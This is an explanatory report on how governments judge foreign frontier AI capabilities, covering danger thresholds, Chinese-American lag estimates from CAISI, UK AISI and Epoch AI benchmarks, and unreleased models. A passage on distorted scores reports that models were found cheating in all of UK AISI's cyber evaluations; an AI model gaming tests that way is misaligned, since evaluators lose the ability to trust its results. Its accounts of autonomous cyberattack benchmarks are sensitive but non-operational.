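# Assessing Foreign AI Capabilities and the Chance of a Dangerous AI Development Abroad

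## What is being estimated, and who counts as foreign

Assessing foreign AI capabilities means judging what AI developers beyond a government's legal reach can do, how soon one of them might build something dangerous, and whether the government would know about it. Intelligence services have long made similar judgements about missiles and nuclear weapons. But private companies do most of the work in AI, and the product is a file that a developer can keep on its own machines for months before outsiders see it.

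The judgement concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic lead in building them, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls this a two-country race and says that outsiders seldom see its true state because the governments and companies of both countries have little reason to disclose their progress or difficulties. When DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed well and was efficient to train, in January 2025, many observers decided that the gap between the two countries was far narrower than they had thought, although the gap itself was the same as the week before.

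### Three questions that people run together

The question of how far along a foreign country is in AI may be about what its models can do now. A full answer has to include models that developers have built, and may use internally, but have not released. Testing only released models gives something closer to a minimum estimate.

Or the person may want to know how likely a developer abroad is to cross some stated danger line, either before any developer at home does or by a given date. These two probabilities can be very different. If a foreign country trails by a steady nine months and a developer at home crosses the line in January, the foreign country has no chance of crossing first but a high chance of crossing by the end of the year. Two officials who each quote a different one of these numbers will sound as if they disagree.

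Another question is whether the government would find out in time, which depends on how long the response takes. If hospitals and power companies need six months to repair their software, and the government learns of the project only three months before it becomes dangerous, it has detected the project too late for them to finish the repairs.

The odds of detection also affect how much a government should infer from finding nothing. Suppose analysts put the chance that a rival is running a covert project (one whose sponsors deliberately hide it from foreign governments) at 20 per cent, and their sources have a 50 per cent chance of detecting such a project within a year. If the sources never raise false alarms, a year without a detection lowers the chance that the project exists only to about 11 per cent, which is 0.2 × 0.5 divided by (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8). If the sources had a 90 per cent chance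 of detecting it, the chance would fall to about 2 per cent.

### Capability thresholds

The danger line can be defined as a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which people judge a model to pose a new kind of danger. Two examples from companies' safety policies show how such definitions work.

One concerns autonomous cyberattack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the company's "Critical" level. The model may be able to find zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers do not know about) and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many well-defended real systems and without human intervention. Or it may be able to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only the goal. OpenAI published this on 7 August 2026, the day after its staff concluded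 that they could not rule out that level for a model in development. It released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September and confirmed in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that this was its first to reach Critical. Between those dates, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced that it was rewriting the framework that contains the definition, so the threshold may change.

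The other example is automated AI research, which matters because a developer whose models help build better models could reach every other threshold sooner. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace, provided that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling is a demanding standard. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of training grows 9-fold. A year at double the pace has to contain two normal years of progress, which means 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

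Even insiders found it hard to tell whether that had happened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows Anthropic's statements through the autumn. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In October, Anthropic warned prospective investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened once. On 10 November it declared the threshold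 met, based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic could consult its own logs, staff and computers. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported the company's count that its model Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. A foreign government would have almost none of this access, and should expect to know only roughly when such a threshold was crossed, if it notices at all. The cyber threshold is easier to test from outside once a model is on sale, but competent analysts could still disagree about what counts as "many" systems or "hardened" targets.

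### The inputs and their traces

Since the finished model may stay hidden, analysts also look at what goes into it: chips, algorithms, data and skilled people.

Chips are the easiest to follow. They are physical and expensive, few companies can make the best ones, and large numbers of them need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. So they show up in sales records, customs data, construction sites and power contracts.

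Algorithms, the methods by which a developer turns computing power into ability, are close to the opposite case. Anyone can read the papers and code a developer publishes, but a developer that publishes nothing may show no sign of its progress until a model appears that is better than its chips would suggest, which is roughly what happened with R1. Analysts who count only chips will miss algorithmic progress, which in Anthropic's illustration above contributes as much to a year's growth as extra computing power does.

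The evidence about data is patchier. Website owners can see automated programs copying their pages, and purchases of specialist data involve contracts and sellers. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs to give it some of the same abilities, can show up as unusual traffic to the model being copied. Skilled people leave traces when they publish, change employers, travel and answer job advertisements. Their number used to be a fair guide to the size of a research effort, but it becomes a worse one as AI systems take over the work. Mint reports about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

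A country can also acquire a capability without most of these inputs. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes a scenario in which a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model, the numbers that training produced. The thief still needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than its developer needed to train it. After the theft, an estimate based on the thief's own laboratories and training runs would be badly wrong.

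### Whose jurisdiction

A model's developer, data centre, chip owner and users can all be in different countries, so "foreign" can be ambiguous. For example, a Chinese developer could train a model in a Malaysian data centre, on chips owned by a Singaporean company, and sell it to users in Brazil. The firm that operates the data centre may come from a fifth country.

Under international law, a state may regulate what happens on its soil or has substantial effects there (the territorial principle). It may also regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad (the nationality principle). A government might therefore be able to regulate a data centre in another country through the operator, if the operator is one of its own companies. Operators could keep records of who uses the computing power, check what AI companies say about their use of it, and enforce rules.

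In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far this route extends. They searched public sources on 193 countries and compiled a dataset of 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. They recorded each operator's nationality where they could find it. Because few projects disclose their computing power, they used the money invested as a stand-in.

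| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic company (outside the US and China) | 10% | 11% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of value rises to 56 per cent. An industry estimate puts 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity on American soil. Richardson and colleagues add 48 per cent of the remainder and calculate that Washington might claim some jurisdiction over 76 per cent of global capacity.

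That last number is uncertain because it combines a share of capacity with a share of dollars, some of them for unbuilt data centres. China under-reports its projects, which would make 76 per cent too high. The unidentified operators have the opposite effect, since American firms account for about three quarters of the value where the operator is known. Data collection also stopped in the third quarter of 2024. Despite these problems, the study supports a more modest finding, that a data centre's location is a poor guide to which government can get information out of it. A legal claim is also much weaker than control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between the states involved. The study does not cover who owns the chips.

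### Abroad includes allies

For the United States and China, "foreign AI" mostly means each other's systems. For every other state, almost all frontier development is foreign, and much of it happens in a country that may be a close ally. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But DeepMind's parent company is in California, so it is hard to classify the lab as simply domestic or foreign.

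For Germany and India, OpenAI is a foreign developer, and its GPT-6 Astra crossed a dangerous threshold in September 2026. Most governments presumably learned of this from OpenAI's website. The company chose to give them nearly four weeks between the first notice and the release. An ally may share more than a rival would, but its companies owe a foreign government very little, and collecting intelligence on a friend risks diplomatic damage. *AI slow down* (Kumari 2026), written from New Delhi, adds that if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race, countries outside it may also have less influence over the rules.

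### What governments decide with the estimate

Defensive preparation, such as repairing a hospital's systems, depends on whether anyone, anywhere, will cross a threshold by a given date, and hardly at all on who crosses it first. Wasil and colleagues recommended that the American government write response plans with defined triggers, run drills, staff a hotline with AI specialists, interview developers' employees regularly and place auditors inside the companies. The interviews and auditors would work for domestic developers, but a government cannot impose them on a company in a country that refuses them, so it must rely on weaker evidence about foreign developers.

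Export controls rest on a different judgement, that foreign developers are short of chips and cannot easily make up the shortage with better algorithms or domestic hardware. DeepSeek reportedly trained its later V4 model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. V4 remained behind the frontier, according to JPMorganChase, so both supporters and critics of the controls can cite it as evidence.

The most contested decision is how far a country can slow its own developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing the pace of AI improvement so that safety work can catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes three steps: placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating among democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, which he acknowledges would be difficult to verify. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,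 2026) rejects an outright pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Any slowdown therefore has to leave the United States ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would protect the American lead with chip restrictions and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. Kumari reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because the United States is ahead and must not lose that position.

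So both men's arguments depend on the lag, the time another country's models take to reach a level of ability after the leading country's models do. Anthropic makes a related argument about companies, that if one careful developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The strength of that argument depends on how close behind they are. Measured lags are months long, and estimating how a slowdown at home would change the chance of a dangerous development abroad requires forecasting models.

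### Probability and confidence

Intelligence analysts report two kinds of uncertainty, and readers often mix them up. Probability is how likely a claim is to be true, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that judgement is. For example, analysts might judge that a developer in Country X will probably (60 to 70 per cent) have a model able to run a full cyberattack unaided by the end of 2027, but have low confidence in that judgement because it relies on tests of released models and on one source in one company.

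Low confidence means that one good new source could move the 60 to 70 per cent estimate a long way in either direction, not that the attack-capable model is less likely. An analyst can also put the chance of heads at 50 per cent and be very confident of it after examining the coin. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American drafting standard, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

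Each kind of evidence helps with some of the three questions and does little for the others.

| Evidence | Question it mainly bears on |
|---|---|
| Tests of released foreign models | What foreign models can do now |
| Human sources, public records, network traffic | What unreleased models can do; whether warning would come in time |
| Chip counts | How likely a crossing is by a given date |
| Satellite images, heat, electricity use | Whether a large hidden project would come to light |
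| Declarations, inspections, metering | Whether warning would come in time, if the other state cooperates |
| The record of past estimates | How far to trust any of the answers |
| Forecasting models | How likely a crossing is, first or by a given date |
| Hotlines and shared warnings between states | Whether warning would come in time |

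## Tests of released foreign models

Foreign governments can test a model once its developer has released it. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them without the developer's permission or an account. Turning the test scores into an estimate such as "China is eight months behind" is harder than running the tests.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the American government. In September 2025, it tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. On software and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more than the best DeepSeek model. In December, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was only a modest improvement on that DeepSeek model. In both summaries, CAISI compared percentages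 on each benchmark. By the spring of 2026, it was also reporting the gap between models in months.

### From scores to months

The clearest example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April. It used a method called item response theory, which comes from the study of exams. From a record of which students answered which questions correctly, the method estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is, both at once. CAISI put AI models in the place of the students and benchmark tasks in the place of the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

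p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. The odds, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, which here covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

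This is the one-parameter version of the method, in which tasks differ only in difficulty. CAISI chose it because it was simple and predicted results well. Its drawback is that it gives each model a single ability score for all tasks, so if a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking, the score describes neither skill accurately.

The results also depend on the weighting of the tests. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. Otherwise the benchmarks with the most tasks would dominate, since its set of hacking challenges has 285 tasks and one of the mathematics tests has 30. But equal weighting also means that mathematics, where the best American and Chinese models are nearly level, counts as much as cyber, where they are far apart.

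CAISI reports ability on a scale like that of chess ratings, on which 400 points stand for a tenfold change in odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The difference is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4's. What that does to the chance of success depends on how hard the task is:

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance of solving the same task |
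|---|---|
| 2% | 22% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 99% | 99.9% |

Average benchmark scores can differ by much less than this. On FrontierScience, a test of scientific reasoning, V4 scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79, only a 1.3-fold difference in odds. One reason is that benchmarks include tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can, which add little to the gap between the averages. Another is that the 460-point figure covers all five domains, and the two models differ far more on the cyber and abstract-reasoning tasks than on the science questions.

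To measure the lag in months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has the fullest account of this step. For each country, the analysts keep only the frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from that country, and fit a straight line to them by least squares. They start with the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, or the number of months since the American line was at the Chinese line's current level. If the American line is now G points above the Chinese one and rises by b points a month, the lag is G / b.

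A simpler way to check V4's lag is to compare release dates. CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. V4 came out eight and a half months later, on 24 April 2026, so this method also gives a lag of "about 8 months".

V4 appeared about 8 months after an American model had reached the same level of ability. That lag is not the time DeepSeek needs to reach GPT-5.5. GPT-5 scored near 800 in August 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 in April. The American frontier gained about 200 points in six months, and then about 260 in under three. Gaining the 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 would take about 14 months at the earlier pace and four or five at the later one.

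The statistical error is small by comparison. CAISI puts V4's score at 800 plus or minus 28, and 28 points equal about two weeks of progress at the average pace since August 2025.

### Other measurements of the lag

Z.ai, another Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. On a separate scale fitted only to cyber tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI did not give this model's lag in months, but the release dates imply a lag of about six months overall and four on cyber tasks.

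Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on 70 short cyber tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The tasks had four levels of difficulty, ranging from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones for experts with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months before it at every level. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

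The institute also tested the models on simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the cyber frontier even at release. UK AISI's overall estimate of the lag is therefore 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured internally in 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and because a model can stall either because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

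In July the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, and published the results a week after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two experiments. The first used ExploitBench, which has 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The most severe result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the most cyber-capable models averaged 20. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, and on that measure Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading American score was 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails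 frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The second experiment simulated an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. These averages probably understate the gap, since the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

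But Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten tries. The two best closed models (ones whose parameters stay private) had managed it in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the true rate is 10 per cent, an attacker who can keep trying has a 90 per cent chance of success within 22 attempts. UK AISI had estimated the cost of a similar run with GLM-5.2 at $46. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas failed attempts on a real network might well alert the victim. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

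Kimi K3 generated more excitement than these results would suggest. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the model surprised Silicon Valley and ranked third in the world in July on the intelligence index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It had dropped to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models. The blogger TheZvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and thought it probably performed worse in practice than on benchmarks.

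Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index and has tracked the gap between Chinese and American models for longest. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. By this measure, the lag has averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then falls suddenly. When the data end in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months and still growing.

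Epoch AI's more recent work compares open-weight with closed models. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese with American models, because the leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones closed. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months. For cyber alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months as of October, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. A model that far behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

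*How far behind are open models* measures the gap between open and closed models without combining benchmarks. It uses 17 benchmarks and, for most of them, sets a marker at every 5 per cent of the score. The gap is the time between a closed model first passing a marker and an open model doing so. For example, o1-preview passed several markers in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. By the spring of 2026 the gap was 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions.

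| Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro, five domains | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 (from release dates) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 (from release dates) |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, early 2026 | 4 on average |
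| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 |

So the lag is probably between four and ten months, depending on the tests. It is much less clear whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI saw it narrow in cyber capabilities between 2025 and mid-2026. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since, on both its public and private benchmarks.

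### Why other measures show near parity

Some widely quoted figures make the gap look tiny. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 per cent on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, cited a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Both figures are compatible with a lag of eight months.

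One problem is that a percentage of a rating means very little. Arena rates models roughly as chess federations rate players. If the leader has 1,500 points, a 2.7 per cent lead is about 40 points, and voters would be expected to prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change that prediction, but it would shrink the lead to 1.6 per cent. Similarly, V4 Pro is 37 per cent behind GPT-5.5 in CAISI's ratings, but would be 20 per cent behind if every model got another 1,000 points. The lag in months does not depend on where the scale starts.

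Percentages of tasks solved are more meaningful, until the models approach 100 per cent. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100, which left little room for a difference to show. When the weaker model already solves 99 per cent of the tasks, a 14-fold difference in the odds of solving a task amounts to less than one percentage point. An average over several such tests will show near parity whether or not the models are close in ability.

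Arena is also limited because it measures which answers people like. Several models can answer most everyday questions well, so votes may depend on tone and layout. Comparing two short answers also doesn't show whether either model could carry out a 20-hour attack on a company's network.

Then there is the question of who picks the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its technical report, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI got eight months for the same model, largely because it added tests that DeepSeek had not reported:

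| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience (public science problems) | 74% | 72% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly private) | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (private software tasks) | 44% | 60% |

V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 on the public science tests but is well behind on tests whose questions DeepSeek could not easily have seen. The 4-to-6 and 8-to-10-month figures in *How far behind are open models* fit this pattern across many more models. The paper attributes the pattern to developers of open models failing to remove benchmark questions from their training data, tuning their models towards the tests, or both. Researchers call this tuning "benchmaxxing", which Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* defines as focusing a model on the test sets until its real-world performance differs meaningfully from its scores. The same newsletter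 adds that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas American companies take months, so comparing released models makes the Chinese companies look closer to the American ones than they are.

The private tests, however, overstate the gap if exposure to their questions raised the American scores. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and the ARC puzzles have passed through the systems of the closed-model companies.

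A developer's choice of benchmark can mislead even when the developer also publishes its less flattering results. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, against 83.8 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios based *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) on this result. But finding a flaw is only the start of an attack. In Z.ai's other results, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78 for Mythos 5, and completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours, against 247. These results fit Epoch AI's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag for this model much better than the CyberGym scores do.

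Rankings of the most recent Chinese models depend heavily on date and method. In late October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. A month later, after Artificial Analysis had changed its method, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also cited estimates that Chinese models lag by three to nine months. The index is also a poor guide to whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyberattack, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's once higher ranking on general ability doesn't show that it has reached that level too. Finding out would require cyber tests like those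 run on Kimi K3, and the UK AISI list of publications includes no such test of Kimi K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V4.1.

Better measurement may not change many minds. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have put Chinese models months behind throughout the past year, but that people in Washington have kept describing China as catching up.

### The objection that a rival government chose the tests

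A Chinese official has good reason to distrust CAISI's estimate of eight months. The largest gaps come from tests that outsiders cannot inspect. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps its tasks secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it happens to suit the way American models work. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American AI. When CAISI's report on DeepSeek came out in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates".

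CAISI answers that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and selected none because of their results. This addresses the worst suspicion, that it ran many tests and published only the ones DeepSeek failed. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because an agency can often guess beforehand which kinds of test will favour which side.

The better defence is that people with no stake in American policy get similar results. *How far behind are open models* uses private benchmarks from several independent groups and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months, which is, if anything, longer than CAISI's estimate. CAISI's findings also don't all favour American companies. It found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and it placed GLM-5.2 only about four months behind on cyber. Excluding every private test would still leave a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public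 ones, so the objection could cut the estimate roughly in half but would not bring it close to zero.

### Elicitation and hosting

A test measures what a model does under particular conditions and may miss what it could do with more help. Elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and computing budget, can change the results a great deal. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research that rated models by the length of the hacking tasks they could complete, measured in the time a human would need. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

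The effect of extra effort on the lag depends on whether it helps the Chinese or the American models more, and there is evidence for both. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune its set-up to them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. When scores are close to 100 per cent, even a small drop is equivalent to many points on CAISI's scale. If a model's chance on a typical problem drops from 97 to 89 per cent, its odds fall fourfold, which is 240 points and more than half the distance from V4 Pro to GPT-5.5. The effect on the overall score would be smaller, since mathematics is only one domain. On the other side, TheZvi observes that Moonshot's published scores for Kimi K3 all come from running it at maximum effort, which typically uses many more tokens than the leading American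 models use in similar tests.

Giving every model the same number of tokens does not account for differences in price. At the prices UK AISI used, a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. If V4 Pro had a 3 per cent chance of success on each independent run, it would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 70 runs. A test with equal spending might therefore show a smaller lag than one with equal tokens, at least for tasks where a failed attempt does the attacker little harm.

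Cheating also distorts scores. UK AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers may credit a model with skills it never used unless they read the records of what it did.

CAISI downloads open-weight models and runs them on rented American servers, which keeps its private questions from the Chinese developers. It then reproduces some of the developer's published scores to check that it has set the model up correctly. Smaller groups often pay a hosting company to run the model, and bugs at the host can worsen the model's performance without the testers noticing. This would exaggerate the lag, particularly on private tests. The governments tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published its parameters, and the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of their cyber tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based only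 on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

A model may also score low because its developer deliberately limited it. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot intentionally limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If so, a poor result on ExploitBench would be good news about that model but reveal little about what Moonshot can build.

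### Past lags and the next jump

Each of these lags is the time between the frontier reaching a level of capability and Chinese or open-weight models reaching it. A government preparing for an attack wants to know when those models will match today's best American ones. The data leave out levels that those models have not yet reached, so the measured lags can understate how long that will take.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI warned that its 4-to-7-month estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. If a Chinese developer stayed six months behind the old trend, it would match Mythos Preview about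 13 months after April 2026, in May 2027. It could do so much sooner if others can copy what caused the jump, for example by distillation.

The evidence so far is mixed. In August, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. That would mean a Chinese company had nearly caught up with the jump in four months, but the scores may not be comparable because the testers used different set-ups. Epoch AI's broader cyber index puts GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting from its August release, that is January or February, before the jump.

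Each month of lag also means a larger gap in ability than it used to. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the April models then exceeded both trends. A country six months behind has models that can complete tasks about 60 per cent as long as the leader's models can if the doubling time is 8 months, and about 40 per cent as long if it is 4.7 months.

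## Human sources, public records and network traffic

All of these lags are measured from release dates, but a developer's best model may be unreleased. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased model, which it calls Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff use it heavily for coding and for generating training data, and the company has no plans to release it. TheZvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives scores of 62.8 per cent for Model 2 and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5 on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. Anthropic said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

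The gap seems to have grown by 24 November, when Axios published an account based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped to prove hundreds of other results. These abilities are impressive, but they can't be used to calculate the gap in months.

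Much less is publicly known about Chinese companies' internal models. Interconnects says OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better internal models than Z.ai and Moonshot. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it offered the model to its coding subscribers first and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, after selected security partners had evaluated it. Z.ai chose this delay partly because of the model's cyber abilities, and stronger models may lead to longer delays.

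### How release delays distort the lag

Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January and releases it in May. A Chinese developer finishes an equally good model in September and releases it the same day. Analysts who compare release dates will measure a lag of four months, although the Chinese developer was eight months behind. In general,

measured lag = true lag + Chinese release delay − American release delay.

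With a true lag of eight months, the measured lag could be any of these:

| American delay | Chinese delay | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | none | 4 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 1 month | 5 months | 12 months |

The top row is probably closest to the situation in 2026, because Z.ai releases its models much faster. If the American delay were three months and DeepSeek's were a week, CAISI's eight-month lag for V4 Pro would mean a true lag of almost 11 months.

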